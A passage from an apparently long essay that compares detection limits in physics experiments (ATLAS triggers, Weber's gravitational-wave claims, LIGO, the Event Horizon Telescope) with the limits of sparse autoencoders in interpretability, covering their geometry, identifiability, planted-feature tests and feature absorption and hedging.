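Davis's tank produced a few argon atoms a month, whereas the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva produces far more data than anyone can store. Bunches of protons cross inside it about 40 million times a second, and physicists call the record of one crossing an event. ATLAS, one of the two experiments that discovered the Higgs boson there in 2012, uses an automatic system called a trigger to select which events to keep. *A case study in experimental exploration* (Karaca, 2016) gives the rates for the first period of data-taking, which have since changed.

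| Stage | Events per second that remain | Share that this stage keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 40,000,000 | |
| Level 1, hardware | 100,000 | 1 in 400 |
| Level 2, software | 2,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Level 3, software | 200 | 1 in 10 |

ATLAS therefore kept one event in 200,000, and the others were gone for good.

Physicists choose the selection rules, called the trigger menu, before a period of data-taking starts. One rule keeps any event with two isolated photons that each carry at least 20 GeV of energy sideways to the beam (a GeV is roughly the energy of a proton at rest). Physicists include this rule because the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, predicts that a Higgs boson sometimes decays into two such photons. Most of the main rules require high sideways energy because familiar processes rarely produce it and many proposed new particles would.

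An unforeseen particle would pass these rules if it decayed into something energetic. ATLAS even has a few rules that follow from no particular theory, such as one that requires only 200 GeV of missing sideways energy, a sign that something escaped the detector. A particle that left only low-energy traces would be much less likely to pass. In workshop slides, the ATLAS physicist Doglioni (2021) says that rare signals buried in high-rate backgrounds have to be discarded. ATLAS does keep a sample of low-energy events by prescaling. According to ATLAS's *Introduction to Triggers*, a rule, or trigger, with a prescale of 10 accepts one event in ten. But if a new process produced 500 events that satisfied a rule with a prescale of 1,000, ATLAS would on average record half an event.

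More open-minded analysis afterwards can't recover events that the trigger discarded. Nikhef's *A strategy for a general search for new phenomena* describes a search of ATLAS data that assumes no particular new theory and looks for excesses over the Standard Model's predictions in as many kinds of event as possible, but even this search is limited to events the trigger kept. Perovic (2011), in *Theory-Ladenness of Observation in the Experimental Context*, argues more generally that the design of the apparatus and the levels of detection often limit an experiment decisively long before anyone analyses the data.

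In the early 1970s, a team studying neutrino collisions nearly missed neutral currents, a form of the weak nuclear force that theorists had predicted. The experiment's trigger, which determined which events were recorded, required a muon, a heavy relative of the electron. Neutral currents produce no muon, so the experiment could not have recorded them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), the team changed the trigger only after others had impressed on it how much the search mattered to theory. The original design reflected one set of expectations, and physicists recognized what it left out only because of a newer theory.

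In *The Strong and Weak Senses of Theory-Ladenness of Experimentation*, Karaca (2013) argues that an experiment can depend on theory and still be exploratory. He distinguishes two kinds of dependence. In the weak sense, experiments rely on background theories such as electrodynamics. In the strong sense, a theory of the phenomenon itself drives the experiment, from the choice of question to the interpretation of the result. Between 1967 and 1973, physicists at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center fired electrons at protons without an established theory of what was inside a proton. Karaca counts their work, which led to the modern theory of quarks, as exploratory and theory-laden only in the weak sense.

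ATLAS is a harder case because its selection rules come from the theories it is testing. Karaca argues that the selection is still exploratory, since the designers' strategy was to take rules from many rival models, rather than from a single theory, to widen the range of possible results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that ATLAS could find only what the Standard Model predicted. It is less convincing for phenomena that no model suggests, because rules drawn from many models can still miss what all of those models leave out.

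An SAE that describes each activation with 100 latents also leaves out whatever those latents don't capture. But interpretability researchers have one advantage, because anyone can run the model again and examine what the SAE left out.

### Calibration and the experimenters' regress

When nobody has ever detected a phenomenon, it is hard to know whether a new detector works. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in 1985 that this leads to a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. Researchers need a good detector to get a correct result, but they can't tell whether the detector is good without knowing whether its results are correct.

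Collins's main example was Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that two large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's general relativity predicts. Six other experiments found nothing. Whether Weber's detector or the other six were faulty depended on whether waves of that strength were arriving. Experimenters would usually check a detector by calibrating it, feeding in a known signal to see whether it responds. Collins objected that an artificial pulse may differ from a real gravitational wave, so passing the test proves little. In his view, scientists ended the dispute by negotiation, influenced by careers and interests as well as evidence.

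Franklin replied that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's claim. *Experiment in Physics*, which Franklin co-wrote and which argues this side of the case, lists them:

- The critics injected pulses of known energy into their own detectors and found them. Weber's method of analysis failed to find such pulses.
- Weber's method might have been better at finding longer pulses, so the critics applied it to their own data and also searched for long pulses. They still found no waves.
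- The critics exchanged data and programs and confirmed each other's results.
- Weber admitted a programming error that had produced false coincidences between the two bars, and had also reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.

Collins is right that no formal rule dictated the verdict, and that a calibration pulse shows only that a detector responds to pulses of that kind. The same objection applies to tests that plant artificial features for an SAE to find. But the regress is inescapable only if the detector's results are the only evidence that it works. Weber's critics had several other kinds of evidence, and the false coincidences were evidence against his analysis regardless of what a real wave looks like.

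### Searching with and without a template

In 2015 the two LIGO detectors in the United States recorded gravitational waves from a pair of merging black holes. The waves changed the length of each detector's arms by about a billionth of a billionth of a metre, and noise dominated the data. Two of LIGO's searches used matched filtering, in which software compares the data with a large set of templates, the wave shapes that general relativity predicts. In a simplified version, with data d, template h and random noise of standard deviation σ at each moment t, the score is

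ρ = Σ dₜhₜ / (σ √Σ hₜ²)

On pure noise, this score averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. If the data also contain a wave s, the average score becomes

average ρ = c × √Σ sₜ² / σ

where c is the cosine similarity between wave and template, which is 1 if they have the same shape and 0 if they have nothing in common. Suppose that a wave would score 12 against a perfect template and that the search reports anything above 8. If the best available template has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the wave, the average score is 6, and the search will probably miss it.

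LIGO therefore also runs searches that don't use templates and instead look for a burst of extra power in at least two detectors at once. These searches are usually less sensitive and produce more false alarms from stray noise, but they work even if nobody has calculated the wave's shape. Both kinds of search found the 2015 event. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the detection is fairly safe because it didn't require the assumptions behind the templates.

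The masses and spins of the black holes are a greater concern. Physicists infer them by fitting models based on general relativity to the wave, and no model-free method exists to check the results, so using them as evidence for general relativity risks circularity. LIGO's physicists look for signs of trouble in other ways. They subtract the best-fitting wave from the data and test whether only noise is left. They also add adjustable terms to the templates so that the templates can fit a wave that departs from Einstein's theory.

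### The black hole image

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) is a network of radio telescopes spread across the Earth. Each pair measures one component of the picture, a wave pattern with a certain spacing and direction. When the EHT observed the centre of the galaxy M87 in 2017, it had too few telescopes to measure most of the components. Infinitely many pictures fit such data, so an imaging algorithm has to select among them. Some algorithms build the picture out of points of light, while others select a picture that fits the data and is also smooth or compact.

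The EHT divided its imaging experts into four teams that worked without contact, to keep shared expectations out of the result. All four produced a ring. The collaboration then chose settings for three software pipelines by testing them on synthetic data from known shapes, including a ring, a crescent, a filled disk and a pair of blobs. Settings that turned disks into rings would have done badly. On the real data, all three pipelines produced a ring that was brighter on one side and dark in the middle. As Doboszewski and Elder describe, the researchers then blurred the pictures to match the least sharp of the three, which lost detail but made the claim safer.

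The EHT's estimate of the black hole's mass is less well supported than the ring. Three methods each gave about 6.5 billion times the mass of the Sun, but all three used the same library of simulations, which assumes general relativity, so an error in the library could have affected them all. The imaging algorithms that produced the ring assumed much less about the source. Astronomers can also estimate the mass without the library, from the motions of stars or gas. Those two methods disagree by nearly a factor of two, and the EHT's figure is close to the one from stars.

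Makoto Miyoshi, Yoshiaki Kato and Junichiro Makino reanalysed the public data in 2022 and found no ring. Their picture shows a core with three bright spots and a jet extending from the core. They noted that the array had a gap in its coverage for patterns with a spacing of about 40 microarcseconds, close to the ring's diameter. They argued that this gap, together with too narrow a field of view, had created the ring. They also reported getting rings even from simulated data of a single point of light.

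The EHT rejected this analysis, and several outside groups recovered the ring using their own methods. Because these groups all used the same 2017 data, their agreement does less to rule out an effect from a gap in the coverage. The 2018 observations are more informative because a new telescope in Greenland had changed the array's coverage. They showed a ring of about the same size. The objection was reasonable, but the evidence now strongly favours the ring.

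### Seventy analyses of one set of brain scans

The EHT's teams all arrived at the same basic shape, but a much larger comparison in neuroscience was less reassuring. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues gave 70 teams the same brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. The scans came from functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks oxygen in the blood as an indirect sign of brain activity and needs many processing steps. Each team tested the same nine hypotheses, for example that activity in a certain region rises with the size of a possible win, and answered yes or no to each.

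No two teams processed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams reported a significant effect. For three others, about 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. Averaged over all nine hypotheses, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority, compared with half if the teams had split evenly.

Some of the variation came from identifiable choices. For instance, teams whose processing left the images smoother tended to report more effects. Before the teams applied a threshold for significance, most of their maps of brain activity correlated well with each other, even when their answers differed. Much of the disagreement therefore arose in the last steps, when each team decided how strong an effect had to be to count and where the brain region began and ended.

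## Mathematical analysis of what each tool can and cannot detect

The brain-imaging teams learned how much their choices mattered by comparing finished results. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers can work out some of this in advance because the encoder is a short formula. They can derive from it which sets of activations a single latent can pick out, and therefore which concepts it is bound to miss or blur.

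### The region where a latent fires

An encoder first computes a list of scores v, one per latent, and then applies the function g. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, showed that in common SAEs g amounts to a projection, or a simple combination of projections. A projection replaces v with the nearest point in a fixed set S:

g(v) = the point π in S that minimises ‖π − v‖²

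For ReLU, S contains every list without negative entries. For TopK, the lists in S must also have at most k entries above zero. The scores (3, −1, 2) therefore become (3, 0, 2) under ReLU and (3, 0, 0) under TopK with k = 1. JumpReLU combines two projections of this kind. These SAEs differ mainly in S, which limits the solutions that training can reach.

With ReLU, latent i fires on an activation x when wᵢ·x + bᵢ is above zero. The points where this sum is zero form a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three), and the latent fires everywhere on one side of it. JumpReLU's threshold shifts the boundary but leaves it flat.

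With TopK, a latent fires when its score is among the k highest, so the region of activation space where it fires depends on all the other latents. Scaling the activation up or down scales every score by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking, so whether the latent fires depends on the activation's direction but not its length. The region is a set of wedges that start at the origin and widen outwards indefinitely. Most TopK SAEs subtract a learned offset first, which only moves the point where the wedges meet.

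Hindupur and colleagues then infer the assumptions behind each tool. A latent stands for one concept only if its region contains that concept's activations and no others. Reading ReLU latents as concepts therefore requires that a flat boundary can separate each concept from everything else. For TopK latents, concepts must lie in different directions. They must also all have the same number of dimensions, because TopK allots k latents to every activation, however many directions the concept varies along.

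These assumptions are often doubtful for real models. Hindupur and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while the truth of a statement may take only one. They also cite networks that distinguish some items by the length of the activation vector rather than its direction.

### SpaDE and four tests

The same group built SpaDE (Sparsemax Distance Encoder), an SAE based on a different assumption. Each latent has a prototype, a point in activation space. The latent's score is −λ times the squared distance from the activation to that point, where λ is a learned scale. SpaDE then projects the scores onto the set of nonnegative lists that sum to 1. If λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 2, the latents' values are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the second prototype were much farther away, only the first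 latent would fire, so the number of active latents can vary.

| Tool | Where one latent fires | Assumption about concepts | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each from the rest | Number varies |
| TopK | Wedges meeting at one point | They differ in direction and have equal dimension | At most k, the same limit for every input |
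| SpaDE | A patch around a prototype | They lie at a distance from each other | Number varies |

The first test used six round clusters of points in two dimensions, each standing for a concept. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, alternately at distances 1 and 3. A straight line can separate any outer cluster from the rest. But the inner clusters lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any line with an inner cluster on one side also has an outer cluster on that side. Hindupur and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if a latent fires on all of a cluster's points and no others. ReLU and JumpReLU scored 1 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one, while SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both.

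The theory does not explain why TopK did somewhat poorly on both clusters, since the clusters did lie in different directions. With many latents active, TopK achieved the lowest reconstruction error of the four tools by using just two latents as axes for all the data, so neither latent represented a particular cluster. Even when a tool's assumption holds, training may not find the latents that match the concepts.

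In the second test, five clusters in a 128-dimensional space varied along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK could explain 80% of a cluster's variance only if k exceeded the cluster's dimension. The other tools used more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters.

The last two tests used activations from trained networks. The first network was a two-layer language model that had learned an artificial grammar, with parts of speech as the concepts. The second was DINOv2, an image model, with ten classes of photograph as the concepts. In both tests, SpaDE's best latents matched the concepts most closely, and they matched four of the photograph classes perfectly. Tuning doesn't explain SpaDE's lead in the grammar test, because Hindupur and colleagues reported the other tools at their best settings but used settings for SpaDE that they had chosen on the artificial clusters.

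But all four tests used mutually exclusive concepts, which suit a tool that sorts activations by their nearest prototypes. A language model's activation usually combines several concepts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, proved that such combinations are a serious obstacle for prototypes. Suppose each activation is the sum of a weekday part and a colour part at right angles to it. A prototype near the data then has to lie near one of these sums, and so away from the weekday parts themselves. Covering every combination of seven weekdays and five colours would take 35 prototypes, but only 12 directions. When they trained SpaDE on Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, it explained about 62% of the variance, compared with 84% or more for the other SAEs.

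The poor results for ReLU also depend partly on reading latents one at a time. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, derived exact conditions in terms of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses a set of points. Leaving aside points that lie exactly on an edge, the conditions are:

- One ReLU latent can isolate a concept if the concept's hull does not overlap the hull of everything else.
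- A group of ReLU latents that all fire together can isolate it if no other point lies inside the concept's hull.

The inner clusters fail the first condition but meet the second, because several flat boundaries together can enclose them. In a similar test by Zhang and colleagues, the F1 score for a surrounded cluster rose from 0.405 with one ReLU latent to 0.887 with seven. But no such group of latents can isolate a ring-shaped concept with another concept in its middle. Zhang and colleagues also found that a single TopK latent scored best for 12 of 15 concepts in photographs and restaurant-style reviews, so TopK's poor performance on the six clusters does not show that it performs poorly in general.

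### Concepts that lie on curves

Many concepts vary continuously and don't form clusters. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature or the year, and looked at the activations in one layer. The days of the week formed a circle, the years a helix and the colours a curved bowl. When the researchers moved an activation along one of these shapes, for instance from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions changed smoothly, which is good evidence that the model uses the shape.

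Mathematicians call a smooth curve or surface a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear representation hypothesis by treating an activation as a sum of points, one from the manifold of each active concept. If every manifold is a straight ray, this reduces to the original hypothesis.

They distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it, with one latent for each dimension of the flat space that contains the manifold. A circle takes two latents, which work like map coordinates, and neither means much alone. In *tiling*, different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. There may be one latent for each weekday, for example, or there may be *dilution*, in which many latents with overlapping stretches fire in varying combinations and no small group accounts for the whole manifold.

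Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture must happen under these conditions:

1. The manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions.
2. The dictionary contains k directions that together span exactly that space.
3. No two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, of 1/(2k − 1) or more.
4. The reconstruction error on the manifold is small.
5. An idealised procedure, rather than the trained encoder, chooses the active latents.

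The third condition is strict. For a circle, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3. Among any three directions in a plane, two have an absolute cosine of at least 0.5, so a third direction in the circle's plane violates the condition. The theorem therefore rules out by assumption the redundant directions that tiling produces. It also doesn't cover the trained encoder, which may choose latents less well than the idealised procedure.

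To test SAEs against known answers, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of points from four manifolds, plus a little noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and let between 3 and 25 be active at once. Capture was best with around four active latents. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared latents, and with many more, the SAE moved into dilution. The peak at four is a little surprising because most of these manifolds need two or three dimensions, so capturing four of them fully would take about ten active latents. The peak probably marks a compromise rather than complete capture.

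In Llama, SAEs of five designs showed dilution. Rebuilding a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions. On the helix of years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, and others on particular decades. A researcher who looked at only one of these latents could give it a sensible label without noticing that it belonged to a larger structure. Individual latents matched poorly from one SAE to another, but the relationships between points along a manifold were highly consistent across SAEs. To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues searched for latents that fire together more or less often than their overall firing rates would predict. The search recovered the temperature and colour manifolds and found a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard the search as a workaround because its results depend on how cleanly the SAE has tiled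 the manifold.

### How different dictionaries can fit equally well

Suppose that activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and that only one latent may be active at a time. The best an SAE can do is to represent each activation by the nearest direction in its dictionary. If the angle between the two is φ, the squared error is sin²φ. With m evenly spaced directions, φ is never more than 180/m degrees, and averaging over the circle gives

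mean squared error = 1/2 − sin(2π/m) / (4π/m)

For three directions, the reconstruction error is 0.293, the lowest that any arrangement of three can achieve. The formula doesn't include the angle of the first direction, so rotating the whole dictionary by 60 degrees leaves the error unchanged. Each new direction then lies midway between two old ones, and the highest cosine similarity between an old and a new direction is only 0.5. A researcher who compared the two dictionaries would find no matching directions and could not use reconstruction error to choose between them.

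With seven directions, the error falls to 0.064. Even at the worst rotation, each direction is within 26 degrees of one in the other dictionary, a cosine of 0.90. The two dictionaries look very similar only because seven directions around a circle are closely spaced, so the match is not evidence that the directions in either dictionary are special.

Real activations are rarely spread so evenly, and clumps can determine which dictionary is best. If the seven weekdays are seven equally spaced and equally common points on the circle, seven latents can match them exactly. But with three latents, the best solution divides the week into two pairs of neighbouring days and one group of three, and this division can start on any day, so there are seven equally good dictionaries. Only two of the seven contain a latent for just Saturday and Sunday, which a researcher would naturally label "weekend",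 even though all seven come from the same model.

Adding latents doesn't lead to a final list either. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that as a dictionary grows, its best solution keeps dividing the data until every distinct direction has its own latent. The circle has infinitely many directions, so the dividing would never end there.

### When the data allow only one answer

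A problem is identifiable if the data allow only one answer, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. The even circle is not identifiable. A much older example is a pair of independent quantities that follow the same bell curve. Rotating their axes by any angle produces two new quantities that are also independent and bell-shaped, so no analysis can reveal which pair generated the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) avoids this problem by assuming that the original quantities are not bell-shaped.

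The modern discussion of this problem in neural networks goes back to a 2019 paper by Francesco Locatello and colleagues, who studied autoencoders meant to recover the separate factors behind a set of data. As Hindupur and colleagues summarise the result, an autoencoder is not guaranteed to recover the true factors unless its design includes assumptions about how those factors produced the data.

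For SAEs, the main assumption of this kind is sparsity. Classical theory makes it precise using the *spark* of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero even though the weights are not all zero. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that if the spark is greater than 2m, an activation has at most one description that uses m or fewer directions. If two different descriptions of this size gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2m directions equal to zero, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

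The earlier example with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8) has a spark of 3. Descriptions with one active latent are therefore unique, but those with two need not be, which is why (3, 4) could be either 3A + 4B or 5C.

This argument assumes the dictionary is known, but an SAE also has to learn it. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) derives a classic uniqueness result for that harder problem. The result requires features to combine exactly linearly, a strict limit on how many are active, and a condition on the spark. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a version for an unknown number of features, again with a limit on how many can be present at once. This version identifies the smallest set of features that accounts for the data. If a model computes "French" and "question" separately but the text always contains them together, that set would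 have one feature for both.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that an SAE fully recovers the true features when they are extremely sparse, so that almost every activation contains just one. The theorem also requires every pair of feature directions to be at least 90 degrees apart, which limits an n-dimensional space to 2n features. For Gemma-2-2B's 2,304-dimensional activations, the limit is 4,608, far fewer than the tens of thousands of latents that researchers commonly train. Under the superposition hypothesis, a model can store many more features than that, and SAEs of such models typically use dozens of latents per token. The theorem may help explain why SAEs work in simple cases, but language models almost certainly don't meet its conditions.

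Whether a model stores its variables linearly can depend on how many dimensions it has. *Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) studies networks trained to classify inputs when a set of underlying variables determines the label probabilities. It proves that if the network has at least as many dimensions as the labels effectively depend on, the best solution represents the relevant variables linearly. If the variables are also sparse and a spark condition holds, sparse dictionary learning can recover them individually. With too few dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear. In a simulation where the labels depended on eight dimensions, nonlinear encoders outperformed linear ones when both had two, four or six dimensions, and the two performed equally well with eight. Predicting the next token is also a kind of classification, but nobody knows how many dimensions it effectively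 depends on, so it is unclear which case applies to a language model.

### Agreement between training runs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, ask that two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data end up with nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same active latents. They don't address whether the learned features are the true ones, but agreement is a minimum requirement for that, because SAEs that disagree can't all have found the true features.

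Two TopK encoders with k = 2 can share a dictionary and still reconstruct the same activation perfectly with no active latents in common. Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is 1.4 times the sum of the first two and also the sum of the last two, so one encoder could use the first pair and the other the last pair. Nelson and colleagues prove that dictionaries with this problem also exist for larger k.

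They also prove a positive result. Two SAEs nearly agree if both reconstruct almost every activation accurately and three further conditions hold. The first concerns the latents active in any two inputs taken together. Their directions must be nearly perpendicular, so that for any strengths z given to these latents

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

with a small δ. The second is that latents occur in varied enough combinations, so that two inputs sometimes share one latent and no others. The third is that the strengths vary freely within each combination. Nelson and colleagues had to correct this last condition after a computer check of the proof showed that the original version was too weak. As the reconstruction error approaches zero with everything else fixed, so does the disagreement.

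Real SAEs fall well short of this. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, the design with the lowest reconstruction error showed slightly less overlap between the active latents of different runs than a standard TopK SAE, even though its runs had agreed almost perfectly on artificial data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. They also stress that meeting their conditions would not show that an SAE had found the true features, or that its latents would stay stable on other kinds of text.

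### When the best dictionary is not the model's

Dorrell works out what any optimal dictionary must look like, without assuming how the data arose. One of his results is that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when one particular other latent is active. This generalises the earlier example of the word "lion". Suppose that a model adds a direction P for words starting with L and, for "lion" alone, also adds a perpendicular direction Q, both of length 1. A dictionary with latents for P and Q needs both of them on "lion", and their strengths add up to 2. A dictionary with latents for P and P + Q needs only the second, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly and treat the other L-words identically, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. Training therefore favours it, even though the model uses P and Q.

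Language has many such nested concepts. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in larger dictionaries into separate latents for base64 digits, base64 letters and base64 that encodes plain (ASCII) text. Dorrell argues that this split is not evidence that the model lacks a general concept of base64, because dictionary learning breaks up hierarchies whether or not the model has them.

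Dorrell also used his conditions to test trained SAEs. The SAEs met the conditions on their training data, but failed them increasingly as the test data became less similar to it. Their dictionaries are therefore close to optimal for a particular body of text, and the best dictionary for the same model would be different on other text.

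## Tests in which the right answer is known

Dorrell's results describe the best possible dictionary, and a trained SAE may fall short of it. Researchers test what trained SAEs return by setting up cases where they know the answer beforehand. They can build artificial activations from directions they chose and check whether the SAE finds those directions. They can also run an SAE on a network that has learned nothing and check whether it reports concepts anyway.

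### 3,200 planted features

Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations in 100 dimensions out of 3,200 random directions. Each direction was present with a probability of 0.00625, independently of the others, so an average activation contained 20 of them. The SAEs had ideal settings for the task: 3,200 latents, one for each planted feature, and a target of 20 active at a time. To score the result, the researchers compared each planted direction f with the closest direction d in the dictionary:

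recovery(f) = max over j of cos(f, dⱼ)

Three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the planted features. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent. JumpReLU and the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested parts of the dictionary must each rebuild the activation alone, did about as badly. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

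TopK's success means that the data determined the answer. Any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are almost certainly linearly independent, so the dictionary's spark is 101 and a description that uses 20 directions is unique. The other three designs learned wrong directions that still rebuilt the activations fairly well. Without the list of planted features, a researcher would have seen only the explained variance.

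In a second version, the features differed in frequency, from about 3 in a million activations to 6 in 100. All four designs now explained about 0.71 of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. So few features can explain this much variance because the most common 9% account for nearly 60% of all occurrences. Missing one of the rarest features increases the reconstruction error about 20,000 times less than missing one of the most common. If real features vary in frequency in a similar way, the absence of a latent for a rare concept is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

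### Feature absorption

Smaller planted tests can show how a dictionary goes wrong. In the earlier example of "lion", the latent for words starting with L did not fire because the latent for "lion" already included the L direction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this pattern feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* and worked out how training produces it.

Suppose a model has a feature S for "starts with S" and a feature T for the word "short", at right angles and both of length 1. S occurs without T on 20% of tokens, and the two occur together on 5%. T never occurs alone. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

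encoder rows: S − δT and T

decoder directions: S and T + δS

On a word such as "sun", the activation is S and the latents are 1 and 0. On "short", the activation is S + T and the latents are 1 − δ and 1. The decoder then returns (1 − δ)S + T + δS, which equals S + T. The reconstruction is perfect whatever δ is, but the average sparsity penalty (before multiplying by λ) is

0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ)

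This falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Every small step towards absorption lowers the loss, so training can reach full absorption gradually. If all decoder directions must have length 1, the loss falls by less, but it still falls at each step.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by training an SAE on four planted features, two of which had the frequencies above. When all four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When T occurred only with S, the S latent stopped firing on "short". Absorption was partial when the data was less regular. For instance, when T occurred without S 5% of the time, the S latent still fired on the combination, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

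Spelling also has a known right answer in real models. In a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, one latent picked out words starting with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. To test whether the model still represented the S, Chanin and colleagues asked it for the first letter of "short" and set latents to zero one at a time. Zeroing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the right letter far more than zeroing any other. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The "short" latent was therefore carrying the first-letter information, and the S latent's failure to fire was an artifact of the SAE.

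They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latent is completely inactive and a single other latent takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of standard tests for SAEs, also covers cases where the main latent fires weakly and others make up the difference. Absorption is a problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to flag something such as deceptive behaviour, because the latent could work on nearly every example the researcher checks and still miss an arbitrary few that nobody checked.

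### Feature hedging

Absorption requires enough latents for both features. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) finds a different error when the dictionary is too small. A latent that should represent one feature also takes in part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

Suppose a model has a feature C for computer code and a feature P for Python, again at right angles and of length 1. Code in other languages makes up 30% of the activations and Python code 10%. The SAE has a single latent, whose direction leans from C towards P by an angle θ. The squared error is sin²θ on other code and 1 − sin 2θ on Python code, so the average is

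error = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ)

A latent that represents code alone has θ = 0 and an error of 0.1. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when θ is about 17 degrees. Training therefore favours a latent that is mostly "code" with some "Python" mixed in. This latent fires about 30% more strongly on Python than on other code. A labeller who reads only the passages that activate it most would see nothing but Python, and might well name it "Python".

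A higher sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because Python occurs only in code and the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE on a pair of features like these. The common feature occurred alone in 20% of activations and with the rarer one in another 5%. The latent's similarity to the rarer feature was about a quarter of its similarity to the common one, and the formula above gives 0.24. When two features tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative component of the other feature. When they merely tended to occur together, a high enough penalty could prevent the mixing, and an SAE with two latents learned both features correctly.

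In real models nobody knows the missing features, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, that part should move out. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with between 128 and 65,536 latents, the shift always exceeded the shift along random directions, and it was much larger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer. Random directions may be too easy a comparison, though, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others, and both the new latents and any shift in the old ones are likely to lie along the directions that vary most. The steep change with dictionary size is therefore better evidence for hedging than the fact that the shift always exceeded the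 random comparison.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Condition | One feature nearly always comes with another | Correlated features, one without a latent |
| Effect on a latent | Arbitrary gaps | Traces of other features |
| Worse in | Large dictionaries | Small dictionaries |

Changing the size of the dictionary therefore reduces one error but increases the other. Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption by training small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the input on their own, but this also increases hedging.

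### What planted data presuppose

All these artificial activations are sums of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, so they satisfy the linear representation hypothesis by construction. If an SAE recovers the planted features, this shows that the tool works on models that satisfy the hypothesis, but not whether language models satisfy it. A failure is more informative, because the data suit the SAE's assumptions.

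Even so, a planted test may be harder than the real task in other ways. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 features per dimension, where earlier tests had used about two, because researchers often train dictionaries with 32 latents per dimension. But nobody knows how many features per dimension a language model has, and the size of a dictionary doesn't establish it. Their features also occurred independently, and they argue that realistic correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran the four designs on a separate benchmark with more structured correlations. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a planted feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. The ranking was the same, but Collins's objection to artificial calibration pulses applies to this benchmark too, because its data are also artificial.

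The spelling test uses a real model's activations, and anyone can look up the right answer in an English dictionary. But it too relies on part of the hypothesis, because the researchers found the "starts with S" direction by training a linear classifier on the activations, and such a classifier can only return a single direction.

### The dead salmon

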